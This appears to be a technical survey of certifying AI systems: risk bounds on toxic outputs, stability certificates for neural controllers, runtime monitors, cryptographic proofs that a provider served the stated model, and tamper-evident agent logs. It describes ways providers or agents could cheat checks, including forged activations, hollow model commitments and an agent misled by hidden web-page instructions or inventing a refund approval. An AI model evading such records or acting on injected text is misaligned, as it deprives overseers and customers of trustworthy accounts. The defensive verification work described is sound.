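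Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the probability of a violation is above 10%, and safe otherwise. They built a set of 5,000 prompts meant to provoke toxic answers and drew 300 at random. For Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, the program certified 54 prompts as risky and 142 as safe, and left 104 undecided. For Gemma-3-12B, it certified 281 as risky and one as safe. The binomial bound then shows, with 95% confidence, that at least 13.8% of the whole set is risky for Qwen3-4B and at least 90.3% for Gemma-3-12B. These lower limits are valid because undecided prompts are counted as not risky, but the method gives no upper limit on the share of risky prompts.

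Wadhwa and colleagues also implemented Nazeri and colleagues' method and ran it on 50 prompts per task. With a similar budget, it certified fewer prompts as risky than Wadhwa and colleagues' own program did, on both models and both tasks. But the 10% threshold suits a program that starts with the most likely answers, whereas Nazeri and colleagues designed their method to find very unlikely ones.

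Both methods need the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can use them on models with published weights but usually not on commercial services. Answer length is a bigger limitation. The number of branches grows quickly as answers get longer, so Wadhwa and colleagues cut them off after 16 or 32 tokens. Safe behaviour can be especially hard to certify, because a model can phrase a refusal in many ways, each too unlikely for the program to examine.

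A lower limit on harm is easier for others to check than to find. Given a list of harmful beginnings, a checker can confirm that none is the start of another, run the model on each one to recompute its probability, and add up the results. The checker has to allow for small differences in these probabilities from one run to the next. Wadhwa and colleagues give this variation as one reason their counts shifted by up to two prompts per category when they repeated an experiment with a larger budget.

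## Certificates for learned controllers when the environment is modelled

The certificates described so far treat each input separately. A controller needs a different kind because its output helps to determine its next input. A network that flies a drone reads the drone's position, speed and tilt, sets the rotors, and then reads the new values that result. These values together are the *state*. If π is the controller and f is a model of the drone and the air around it, the next state is

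x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t)) = g(x_t).

A bound on a single step may be of little use over a long run. Suppose the state is one number that should stay between −1 and 1, and no step changes it by more than 0.1. Starting from 0, it stays within the limits for ten steps but can leave them on the eleventh. A proof about runs of any length needs an *invariant set*, a set of states from which every step stays inside the set.

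### What the network proof covers

Suppose the environment follows the rule

next x = 0.5x + u,

where u is the controller's output. The designers wanted u = −0.2x, and the trained network comes close:

u = −0.2x + e, with |e| ≤ 0.1.

Together these give next x = 0.3x + e. From any state with |x| ≤ 1, the next state is at most 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 in size, so it is still between −1 and 1. The same argument applies to every later step, so the system never leaves the set.

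A neural-network verifier can prove that π(x) differs from −0.2x by at most 0.1 for every x between −1 and 1. But the rule "next x = 0.5x + u" is an assumption about the environment, which engineers derive from physics or fit to measurements. If the true coefficient is 1.2 instead of 0.5, the proof about the network remains valid, but the next state is x + e, as in the opening example, and the state can drift out of the set in eleven steps. Any coefficient from −0.7 to 1.1 keeps the state in the set, so this controller tolerates a good deal of error in the assumed rule.

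### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

With several state variables, an invariant set can have a complicated shape, so a certificate describes it with a function. A *barrier function* B gives every state a number. The checker has to confirm that

B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x,
B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x, and
B(g(x)) ≤ 0 for every state x with B(x) ≤ 0.

B starts at or below 0 in every run and can never rise above 0, so the run never reaches an unsafe state, where B is above 0. In the example, B(x) = x² − 1 works if all runs start between −1 and 1 and only states outside those limits are unsafe. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a condition on how B changes at each step.

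A barrier function doesn't show that the system makes progress. A hovering drone should return to its target state x* after a push, and a *Lyapunov function* V can prove that it does. The checker needs an invariant set S that contains x*, and a constant κ between 0 and 1, such that

V(x*) = 0,
V(x) > 0 for every other x in S,
V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S.

After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its initial value, so it shrinks towards 0 and the state approaches x*. The states from which this happens form the *region of attraction*, and the certificate shows that S lies inside it.

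If e were always 0 in the example, V(x) = x² would work, because each step would reduce it to 0.09x². But the bound |e| ≤ 0.1 allows the network to output 0.1 at x = 0 and push the system away from its target. With errors up to 0.1, the state is at most 0.4 in size after one step and 0.22 after two. This limit levels off at about 0.143, so the system stays near 0 but may never settle there.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, report that two earlier methods failed to ensure the right controller output at the target state x*, so x* wasn't an equilibrium and the convergence guarantees were unsound. Their own controller subtracts the network's output at x* from its output at every state, which makes the error at x* exactly 0.

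### Checking the conditions over a box

The verifier α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes of inputs, while a set defined by V usually has a curved boundary. Requiring V to fall everywhere in a box would often reject a valid certificate. The 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues therefore defines S as the part of a box D where V(x) < ρ, for some constant ρ, and checks that every x in D satisfies

V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) in D.

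The check does not apply to states with V(x) ≥ ρ, which lie outside S. From a state in S, V decreases and so stays below ρ, and the next state is still in D, so the check also proves that S is invariant. α,β-CROWN treats the controller, the model f and V as one function and applies its usual linear bounds and splitting. The model can itself contain neural networks.

### The learn-and-check loop

For most systems nobody knows a suitable V, so researchers train a network to serve as one, often together with the controller. Training uses a finite number of states, but the conditions have to hold at all of them. The usual procedure is *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*:

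1. A training program adjusts V and π to reduce violations of the conditions at sampled states.
2. A verifier, or a faster search that can miss violations, looks for a state that breaks a condition.
3. If it finds one, the program adds that state to the training data and trains again.
4. If a fast search finds none, a verifier tries to prove the conditions for every state.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) remarks that pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier works surprisingly well on many problems. The training program, like any prover, stays outside the trusted base.

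Networks can still be hard to verify after counterexamples are removed, because the verifier's bounds may be loose enough to force many splits. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) divide D into small boxes, compute an upper bound on the violation in each, and train the networks to lower these bounds. They split the boxes that remain unsettled and later use all the boxes as a starting point for α,β-CROWN.

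The tutorial reports that such *certified training* made a model for a quadrotor, a four-rotor drone, five times faster to verify. Shi and colleagues measured more cases. The table compares their verification times with those for the counterexample-trained models of *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024). The last column gives the volume of the region Shi and colleagues certified, divided by the volume of D.

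| System | State dimension | Time, counterexample training | Time, certified training | Boxes examined | Share of D certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 33 seconds | 1.8 seconds | 12 | 88% |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | no model | 2.7 seconds | 17,940 | 8% |
| Aircraft with vertical take-off, in a plane | 6 | no model | 16 seconds | 41 million | 0.9% |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | 1.1 hours | 49 seconds | 154 million | 1.0% |
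| Same quadrotor, controlled from sensor readings | 8 | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 2.7 billion | 0.1% |

In the last case the controller doesn't see the true state, so the verifier must also cover errors in estimating it. Without the boxes from training, that verification didn't finish within 12 hours. The guaranteed region is small, at 0.1% of D. The shrinking share is partly due to geometry, since even a ball that touches every side of an eight-dimensional cube fills only 1.6% of it.

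All these models advance in discrete steps. When time is continuous, the verifier has to show that the rate of change of V is negative:

∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0.

This expression multiplies the derivatives of one network by a function of another, and linear functions bound products poorly. In the 2025 experiments, Li and colleagues verified a two-dimensional system in 4 seconds, while dReal, a general solver for formulas about real numbers, took almost 11 hours. But they needed 21 hours to verify the pole on a cart, and 58 hours to prove that one set is invariant for a six-dimensional quadrotor, without proving convergence.

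The controller for a twelve-dimensional quadrotor had no proof of stability. More than a million simulated runs all converged, but a longer search often found states where the candidate Lyapunov function V did not decrease. V was therefore not a valid Lyapunov function, though the controller may have been good. If the starting states were drawn independently, a million converging runs give 95% confidence that at most about 3 in a million starts fail in the simulator.

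### Smaller checkers for short formulas

Anyone who receives V must still check that the conditions hold in every state. For a large model, this means checking billions of boxes with a program as complex as α,β-CROWN.

Certificates that are short formulas allow a smaller checker. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, have a language model propose a controller and a certificate as formulas, then try to prove each condition with a general-purpose solver or in the proof assistant Lean, whose small kernel checks the finished proof. In one example with two state variables, runs start within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The language model proposed

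W(x) = 1 − x₁² − x₂²,

which is a barrier function with the signs reversed, so safe states have W ≥ 0. Four conditions needed proof:

- The controls stay within their permitted range.
- W is at least 0 at every starting state.
- W is negative throughout the disc.
- W rises wherever it equals 0, so the motion on that circle points inwards.

Solvers proved the first three. The last contains a cosine and unbounded variables, and the only suitable solver timed out on it. A language-model agent then proved in Lean, on its third attempt, that W rises at a rate of at least 0.3 on the circle.

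The system verified 81 of 105 benchmark problems. Solvers alone would have left 22 of those 81 unresolved. But Cao and colleagues accept a solver's "unsatisfiable" without a certificate, so the solvers are part of the trusted base. One of them is z3, in which Philipp found bugs that produced wrong "unsatisfiable" answers. The method also doesn't yet cover neural controllers, because its controllers are formulas.

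### Random environments

A gust of wind can make V rise for a moment even if the controller is good. For systems with random disturbances, the certificate therefore limits the average change. A *supermartingale* is a quantity whose expected next value, given the present state, is never above its current value:

E[B(next state) | x] ≤ B(x).

Suppose that B is never negative, is at least 1 on all unsafe states, and satisfies this condition until the run ends or becomes unsafe. Then a run that starts at x₀ has

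P(the run ever becomes unsafe) ≤ B(x₀).

If B(x₀) = 0.01, the probability that B reaches 1 is at most 1%, however long the run lasts. B is never negative, so if more than 1% of runs reached 1, the average of B would be above 0.01. But the average starts at 0.01 and can't rise. The general form is *Ville's inequality*: a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ.

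Related certificates bound the probability that a system reaches its goal before it reaches an unsafe state. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains neural networks as such certificates. The higher the certificate's value on the unsafe states, the higher the guaranteed probability. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) lets the certificate change with time, which can tighten the bound.

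*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that starts at distance 10 from its target and stops once the distance is 1 or less. Each step takes it 0.01 forwards with probability ¾ or 0.01 backwards with probability ¼, so the distance falls by an average of 0.005 per step. The distance is therefore a certificate that the robot arrives with probability 1, after about 1,800 steps on average.

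Suppose the model left out a hill between distances 7 and 3, which raises the probability of slipping. Even a slight slope reduces the average fall below the guaranteed 0.005. If the slip probability at the steepest point is 0.35, the robot still advances by an average of 0.003 per step there and will arrive, although its certificate is no longer valid. If the slip probability there is 0.75, the robot moves backwards on average at that point.

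### Limits of dimension and model error

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they and earlier researchers considered only low-dimensional systems, and that verification may be impossible when the dimension is too large. One remedy is to reduce the number of conditions the verifier must prove. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) do this with network designs that make V positive away from the target by construction. They tested this on a pendulum and a path-following vehicle, so their results do not show whether it works for large systems. *Hyperlyve* (2026) divides the proof for a ReLU network into parts that computers can certify in parallel.

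To allow for model error, engineers can add a disturbance w to the model and require the proof to hold for every w within stated limits. In the tutorial's version, V must satisfy

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w),

where ψ(w) limits how much the disturbance can add. If ψ(w) never exceeds v, the state can't leave the region V(x) ≤ ρ as long as v ≤ κρ. At the edge of the region, the guaranteed fall κρ then makes up for the largest possible push. In the example with next x = 0.3x + e + w, we can take V(x) = |x|, κ = 0.7 and ρ = 1. The network's error uses up 0.1 of the available 0.7, which leaves room for any disturbance up to 0.6.

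Verification takes longer with the extra protection, because the verifier has to cover every combination of state and disturbance. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) also reports that training is harder, since V has to decrease under all permitted disturbances. The limit on w is also an assumption. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes earlier work that learned a model of an unknown system from data and used Lipschitz bounds to limit the model's error between measured points. Those error bounds are guaranteed only if the assumed limit on how fast the real system can change is correct.

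Giacobbe and colleagues instead test the certificate while the system runs. Their monitor places imaginary bets that the certificate's value will fall by less than required. It starts with a wealth of 1 and raises an alarm if its wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05. In the robot example, one possible bet multiplies the wealth by 1.375 after a slip and by 0.875 after a forward step. If the robot slips with the modelled probability of ¼, the average factor is 1, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. If the robot slips half the time, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 32 steps.

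A monitor that placed this same bet from the start would have almost nothing left after the roughly 600 steps to the foot of the hill. The method can therefore open new betting accounts along the way and vary the stakes. In Giacobbe and colleagues' tests, bets that gave more weight to recent observations and nearby states detected local violations better. The 5% limit applies only to false alarms, and the method does not guarantee that the monitor will detect a real violation before the system reaches an unsafe state.

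## Proofs that a stated model produced a recorded output

A proof about a network helps only if that network is the one in use. Suppose the shop rents a large language model from a provider to answer customers' questions. The shop sends and receives text but never sees the weights. The provider could save money by running a smaller model or by *quantising* the weights (storing them with fewer digits). It could also make a mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at the AI company Anthropic that kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks. The paper also cites tests of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2, in which some services' tool calls were only 61–72% similar to those of a reference version.

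As with its fraud scores, the shop wants a certificate that y = f(x) for the model f behind a commitment c. The input x includes any instructions the provider adds to the shop's text. Language models usually choose tokens at random, so x also includes the random numbers used to choose them.

Such a certificate doesn't show that y is true or safe. It also doesn't cover what an agent does next, so the shop needs other evidence for that, such as signed logs of tool calls.

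### From weights to a short proof

The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, commonly the root of a *Merkle tree*. To build the tree, it adds random data to each weight and computes a cryptographic hash, a short value that nobody can in practice reproduce from different data. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until only the root remains. To prove the value of one of a million weights later, it reveals that weight, its random data and 20 hashes, from which anyone can recompute the root.

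Next, the provider rounds the weights and *activations* (the outputs of the units) to integers and writes the computation as equations modulo a large prime. Multiplying by a weight matrix gives one equation per output, such as y₁ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. For functions that aren't built from sums and products, such as exponentials, the provider shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

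A large model needs billions of equations. Let e₁, …, eₙ be the differences between their left and right sides, which are all 0 if the provider is honest. The checker picks a random number r and asks whether

e₁ + e₂r + e₃r² + … + eₙrⁿ⁻¹ = 0.

If any difference isn't 0, at most n − 1 values of r satisfy this equation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) draws such numbers from a system with about 2¹⁹² elements. Even a set of a billion equations would then pass with a probability below 10⁻⁴⁸ if any of them were false.

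The checker still can't add up a billion terms, least of all hidden ones. Many systems therefore use the *sumcheck protocol*, which reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about one number. Take a unit with weights 3, 1, 4 and 2 whose inputs are all 1, so that its output is 10. The function

g(a, b) = 3 + a − 2b

gives the four weights when a and b are 0 or 1, and it also has values for all other a and b. Suppose a dishonest provider claims that the output is 11.

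1. The checker asks for g(a, 0) + g(a, 1) as a function of a. The correct answer is 4 + 2a, but its values at a = 0 and a = 1 add up to 10. The provider has to send something that adds up to 11, such as 4 + 3a.
2. The checker picks a random a, say 5. The provider's function gives 19 there, while the correct value is 14. The provider must now defend the false claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 19.
3. It does so with a false function of b, and the checker picks a random b, say 7.
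4. Only a claim about g(5, 7) remains. The correct value is −6, and the commitment to the weights prevents the provider from proving any other.

The functions 4 + 3a and 4 + 2a agree only at a = 0, so a random choice of a almost never hides the error. Each round halves the number of terms, so a billion terms take 30 rounds. The last step requires a *polynomial commitment*, which lets the provider prove the value of g at any point without revealing the weights.

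The checker can learn something about the weights from the function 4 + 2a. A *zero-knowledge* proof masks such messages with random numbers, so that the checker learns only that the claim is true. To avoid a live exchange, the provider can derive each random choice from a hash of everything it has sent so far. The proof is then a single file, but a dishonest provider can keep trying in private until the choices suit it, so the probability of error must be low enough to allow for repeated attempts. The same cryptography can show that an agent's proposed action obeys a policy.

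The commitment must belong to the advertised model, but the proof doesn't establish that it does. Song describes an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider commits to a nominally large model whose weights are mostly zero or otherwise structured to make the computation trivial. The provider can then correctly prove that the output came from those weights.

### What proving costs

Proving a run takes far longer than the run itself. The first row of the table comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, in which Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) timed zkLLM, a proof system for language models, on their own graphics processor (GPU). They took the proof size from the zkLLM paper. The other rows come from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), which also covers a system called DeepProve.

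| System | Model and text | Hardware | Proving | Proof size | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | RTX 3090 GPU | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.36 s |
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters, 1,024 tokens | GPU, using 21 GB of its memory | 34 s | – | 0.00002 s |
| DeepProve | 270 million parameters, 64 tokens | GPU and 60 GB of main memory | 270 s | 12.7 MB | 2.8 s |
| DeepProve | 270 million parameters, 1,024 tokens | GPU and 260 GB of main memory | 1,278 s | 18.1 MB | 5.1 s |

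The two proving times for zkLLM differ by a factor of more than ten. Different hardware may explain part of this, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* leaves out one-off setup work. The checking times differ by a factor of about 130,000, which hardware can't explain, so the two teams presumably timed different steps. Even the faster proof took 341 times as long as an ordinary run of the model.

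Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token for Qwen2.5-32B. At that rate, a proof for 1,000 tokens would take about 15 to 24 seconds. The comparable figure for zkLLM is 30.2 picoseconds, on Llama-2-13B and an A100 GPU. But *Sable*'s GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as an A100, and its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. FlashProve, which does hide the weights, needs 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter and token on an H100 GPU with 24 processor cores. It proved a 400-billion-parameter model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. According to Song, this takes 71 to 93 times the computing time that an ordinary server needs to read the same text.

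Proving a model's output is slow on ordinary processors, even for old models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that DeepProve, using 32 processor threads on texts of 16 tokens, took 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large. *NanoZK* (2026) projects about two minutes for a GPT-2 model on GPUs with 12 parallel workers. The largest layers it measured were 256 numbers wide, compared with 768 in that model.

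The widely repeated estimate that zkLLM would take 18 days for one answer is far too pessimistic. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) reached it in *TOPLOC* by multiplying zkLLM's 803 seconds for Llama-2-13B by 2,000 tokens. They describe the 803 seconds as checking time, whereas Karvonen and Song both call it proving time. More importantly, *Sable*'s figure of 30.2 picoseconds per parameter per token implies that the 803 seconds already covered about 2,000 tokens. A prover can wait until the answer is complete and process all its tokens together.

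Another difficulty is that providers normally serve models in floating-point arithmetic, while the proof uses an integer version that may choose different tokens. Song cites a system whose integer model agreed with the floating-point original on only about 85% of tokens. An honest provider may therefore be unable to prove the answer it sent unless it serves the integer version.

### Spot checks along a random path

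Anchuri and colleagues avoid most of this cost by leaving most of the computation unchecked. The provider publishes a Merkle root for the weights in advance. After a run, it builds another tree over all the activations, and the check proceeds as follows:

1. The provider sends the output and the root of the activation tree.
2. The checker sends a random number. This selects a unit in the output layer, then one of the units that feed into it, and so on back to the input.
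3. For every unit on this path, the provider opens its activation, the activations of all units that feed into it, and the weights that connect them.
4. The checker confirms the openings, recomputes each unit on the path and compares the results.

Testing a single random unit would be less effective than testing a path. Two related models often differ very little in their early layers, so a test there would probably pass. A path always includes a late layer and ends at the input, which the provider can't change.

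A false output can go undetected in the small network that computes the absolute value of x. For x = 0.5, its two ReLU units give h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0, so y = 0.5. A provider could claim y = 0.9 and commit to h₁ = 0.9 and h₂ = 0. The check at the output passes because 0.9 + 0 = 0.9. If the path continues through h₁, the checker computes max(0, 0.5) = 0.5 and rejects the committed 0.9. If it continues through h₂, every value matches, so the checker catches the false output only half the time.

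If a provider alters one unit in a layer of N units, a random path finds it with probability 1/N. Llama-2-7B has layers of 4,096 units, so the checker needs about 12,000 paths to find one altered unit with 95% probability. By then it has recomputed about 95% of that layer.

The method is still much faster than zkLLM. On an RTX 3090, zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-7B, while this method took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the activations and 0.007 milliseconds for each opening. Checking took 12.4 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM. However, the proof is larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB, and it reveals the weights along the path.

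The guarantee is also much weaker. Anchuri and colleagues support only what they call *other-model soundness*, which covers a provider that runs a different model and commits to that model's real activations. As evidence, they compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with the version it was trained from, on 25 texts. The recomputed activations differed by an average of 0.013 in the first block of layers and 0.267 in the last. Rounding also causes small differences, so the checker must set its tolerance above the differences from rounding and below those from using another model.

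Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge activations for Llama-2-7B with gradient descent. In about 3.5 million path tests, the forged activations never came closer than 0.37 to passing. These tests rule out particular attacks, but the protocol allows a simpler one. A provider could run the right model and then raise one output token's score so that the model chooses it. The checker would notice only if its path started at that token. Anchuri and colleagues leave security against arbitrary cheating with language models as an open problem.

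Spot checks are better suited to catching a provider that substitutes models regularly, since even a low chance of detection adds up over many requests. The shop can also send the same request to two providers, as long as at least one is honest. If their results differ, the two can compare commitments at the halfway point of the computation, then halfway through the part where they disagree, and so on, until the shop has only one small step to check.

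### Repeating the computation

Someone who has the weights could run the model again and compare the new output with the recorded one, but an honest provider may fail that test. The order of additions varies with the hardware and the server's load, and it affects rounding. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one scores higher, and once one token differs, the rest of the text may differ too. Karvonen and colleagues cite a study in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters produced 80 different texts in 1,000 runs of the same prompt, even though the program always chose the token with the highest score.

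Some models send each token to only some of their parts, and other users' requests can also affect which parts process that token. On fixed hardware, special software can remove these variations, so the checker can use an exact comparison. Across different GPUs and programs, the checker has to tolerate small differences.

TOPLOC and Token-DiFR both check a recorded output by feeding its text into the model instead of generating a new one. At each position, the model computes scores from the recorded tokens before it, so later positions can still be compared even if the model would have chosen a different token earlier. The checker can also process all positions at once, which Karvonen and colleagues say often gives three to five times the throughput of generation.

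Ong and colleagues designed TOPLOC to compare activations. For every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer, because rounding affects large values least. In 2,000 test runs, 99.5% of these values kept the same exponent (the part of a floating-point number that sets its size), compared with 91.5% of all 4,096 values.

The provider then uses modular arithmetic to find a polynomial that passes through the 128 pairs of position and value. Its coefficients take two bytes each, so the record is 258 bytes, compared with 262 kB for the full activations. The checker recomputes the activations and rejects the record if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits differ too much on average.

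Ong and colleagues report no errors in tests with changed models, prompts and number formats. Karvonen and colleagues found the fixed thresholds too coarse to detect quantisation. They also point out that a provider could write any text, run the right model over it once and submit the resulting activations. The record would pass because it shows only what the model computes when it processes the text, not whether the model generated it.

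Token-DiFR tests the choice of tokens directly. Many programs choose a token by adding random noise to the model's scores. If ℓᵢ is the score of token i, gᵢ is its noise and T is the *temperature*, which sets the amount of randomness, the program picks the token with the largest value of

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ.

A shared starting number, the *seed*, determines all the noise. The checker can therefore compute the same zᵢ, apart from rounding, and measure how far the provider's token falls short:

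δ = (largest z) − (z of the provider's token).

If the best two tokens have z = 5.02 and z = 5.01, rounding may reverse them, but δ is then only 0.01. A different model will sometimes choose a token with a much lower z, so δ is large. The checker caps each δ so that one outlier can't dominate, averages the capped values over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly.

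The method detected 4-bit quantisation within 300 tokens with an AUC above 0.999, so a random batch from the quantised model scored higher than a random honest batch more than 99.9% of the time. Smaller changes can be harder to detect. For one model, variation between honest runs on two types of GPU partly hid a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

The checker needs the following:

- the model's weights and a trusted program to run them
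- the complete prompt, including any hidden instructions, and the output tokens
- the sampling settings and the seed
- a set of honest runs that shows how much variation to allow

A customer of a closed model has neither the weights nor the hidden instructions. For open models, anyone can send requests at temperature 0, which removes the sampling noise and the need for a seed. Karvonen and colleagues used this method to test several services for Llama 3.1 8B.

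### FlashProve-Next and closed models

Song wants to give customers of closed models a proof without changing the arithmetic that providers use. The provider commits once to its weights, number formats, hidden instructions and sampling key. It also commits to a *rounding contract*, a limit on how far each operation's floating-point result may be from the exact one. The model then runs as usual while the software records the inputs and outputs of its operations. Afterwards the provider commits to this record and must then prove randomly selected parts of it.

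For each selected part, a zero-knowledge proof shows that the recorded output lies within the permitted distance of the exact result for the recorded inputs. Every part starts from recorded numbers, so rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer. If the permitted distance is too small for the hardware, proofs of genuine outputs fail, but this doesn't let false proofs pass.

In the default setting, the proof is meant to catch a provider that gets at least half of the computation wrong, measured by cost. Each random sample misses the error with a probability of at most ½, so 105 samples all miss it with a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even if the provider makes 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of success is at most

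2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹.

Song samples three stages, which are reading the input, generating the answer and choosing the tokens. It takes 105 samples from each, 315 in total. A provider that gets just under half wrong can pass every time. Lowering the threshold to 10% requires 691 samples from each stage and about 6.6 times as much proving.

Song built and measured several versions, and the most impressive numbers don't come from complete proofs.

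| What Song ran | Hardware | Proving | Proof size | Checking | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer from Qwen3-0.6B with hidden instructions and reasoning, 315 samples | RTX 4070 Ti SUPER | 3,878 s | 150 MB | 12 s | about 1,000 times as long as generating the answer |
| Full answer from Qwen3-0.6B, 153 samples | RTX 6000D | 570 s | 8.4 MB | 10.8 s | needs a random seed from outside; no completed hidden reasoning |
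| Full answer from Qwen3-4B, 6 samples | RTX 6000D | 273 s | 8.4 MB | 7.2 s | far too few samples for the stated guarantee |
| Parts of a run of Qwen3-30B-A3B | RTX 6000D | 1.5 s | – | 0.02 s | reveals the weights it uses; no link to the answer sent |
| Small test computation with 64 rows | Apple M1 for checking | – | 8.4 MB | 0.01 s | not a language-model answer |

The evidence that these proofs work with hidden weights comes from models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Song proves many parts of the security argument in Lean, but nobody has machine-checked that the program's equations match the formal description. The newer, faster prover lacks a complete proof that it hides everything it should. Hiding the type of network a provider uses is future work.

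In live-serving tests with Qwen3-4B, recording the computation reduced throughput by 1% to 13%. The rounding check rejected no genuine results across about 3.8 million recorded operations and rows from five models. But a default setting in the machine-learning library PyTorch produced errors of up to 39 times the permitted size. Turning that setting off and keeping the final scores in higher precision reduced throughput by 1.2% to 2.7%.

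Song excludes some ways of cheating from the guarantee. In one, a provider sets the internal values for the earlier text to zero above a certain layer, which makes the later steps consistent with each other. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the work of processing the prompt. The effect on answer quality is unknown.

Proving every answer would also take too much computation. The 570-second proof took about 103 times as long as generating the answer. Song therefore suggests committing to every answer but proving only a random 1% of them, which would still roughly double the provider's computation.

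## Records of an agent's run that others can check

The shop needs the trace of the run to show others how its agent handled a refund. An ordinary log file is weak evidence because whoever controls it can edit it. Someone has to prevent further changes to the trace before others can rely on it.

### Hash chains and Merkle logs

Suppose the log of one refund has four records:

1. A customer asks for a refund.
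2. The agent calls the payment tool with the amount €150.
3. The tool reports success.
4. The agent informs the customer.

A *hash chain* computes a hash for each record that also depends on the hash before it:

cₖ = H(record k, cₖ₋₁)

If someone changes €150 to €50, c₂ changes, and so do c₃ and c₄. An auditor who already holds c₄ will notice. But the person who edits the log can also recompute all the hashes, so the chain only helps if c₄ has reached someone else before the edit.

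Chains are slow to check when only one record matters. To connect record 2 to the final hash, the auditor has to recompute every later link, which could be almost a million links in a log of a million records. A *Merkle log* avoids this by storing the records in a Merkle tree, like the one that commits a provider to its model's weights:

```
             root = H(p, q)
             /            \
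      p = H(a, b)      q = H(c, d)
       /     \          /     \
      a       b        c       d
```

Let a, b, c and d be the hashes of the four records. An *inclusion proof* for record 2 consists of a and q, where q is the hash of c and d combined. The auditor hashes the record to get b, combines a and b to get p, then combines p and q and compares the result with the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million records needs 20 hashes, the same number as for a million weights.

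The log's operator signs a *checkpoint*, which contains the root and the number of records. A dishonest operator could still show different logs to different people. To make this detectable, some systems add *witnesses*, outside parties who sign a checkpoint only if it is consistent with every earlier one they have seen.

### Integrity, completeness and truth

A frozen log can be unchanged and still mislead its readers, because it may lack a record or contain a false one.

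| Property | Meaning | What supports it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | nobody changed a record after the freeze | hashes, and a signed root that the log's keeper can't take back | someone changes the record before the freeze |
| Completeness | no record is missing | consecutive numbers, chained hashes, and a recorder that every action has to pass through | the agent acts through another channel |
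| Truth | the record matches what happened | an author who observed the event and has no reason to lie | the author is mistaken or dishonest |

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log, but it can't show that no other record contradicts it. If records are numbered consecutively, a missing number reveals that someone removed a record, but not that an action was never given a number. The shop can reduce this risk by giving the payment system's password only to the recording service, so that the agent can't use the payment system without leaving a record.

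A hash or signature doesn't make a record true. If the payment tool reports success but no money moves, the log will preserve the false report unaltered. An auditor has to know who wrote a record to judge whether it is true.

### A refund request with its evidence attached

Authorship matters most when agents work for each other, since the receiving agent usually has only the sender's account of what happened earlier. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes Proof-Carrying Messages, a protocol in which the sender attaches log records to its claims. In the main example, agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81 and claims that a person, Alice, approved refunds of up to $200 for it. A may have invented the approval, or hidden instructions in a web page may have misled it. A's signature wouldn't prove that Alice gave the approval, because A can sign a false claim.

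A therefore has no signing key. A separate service, the *signer*, holds the keys, decides whether each tool call may go ahead, and keeps a Merkle log that A can't write to. The approval produces three records:

| Event | Record | Author |
|---|---|---|
| A asks for permission to request refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for one hour | a decision to ask a person | the signer |
| The signer puts these terms to Alice | an approval request | the signer |
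| Alice agrees | an approval with her name | the signer, after confirming that the answer came from her |

The signer then issues a *grant*, a signed permission with exactly the terms Alice approved. A writes the message, attaches the grant and the three records, and has the signer sign everything together. The log in this example has nine records, so each inclusion proof needs four hashes.

B can check the message without contacting anyone:

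1. It verifies the signature and confirms that the message is addressed to B and isn't a repeat.
2. It verifies that the three records are in the signer's log and belong to A's run.
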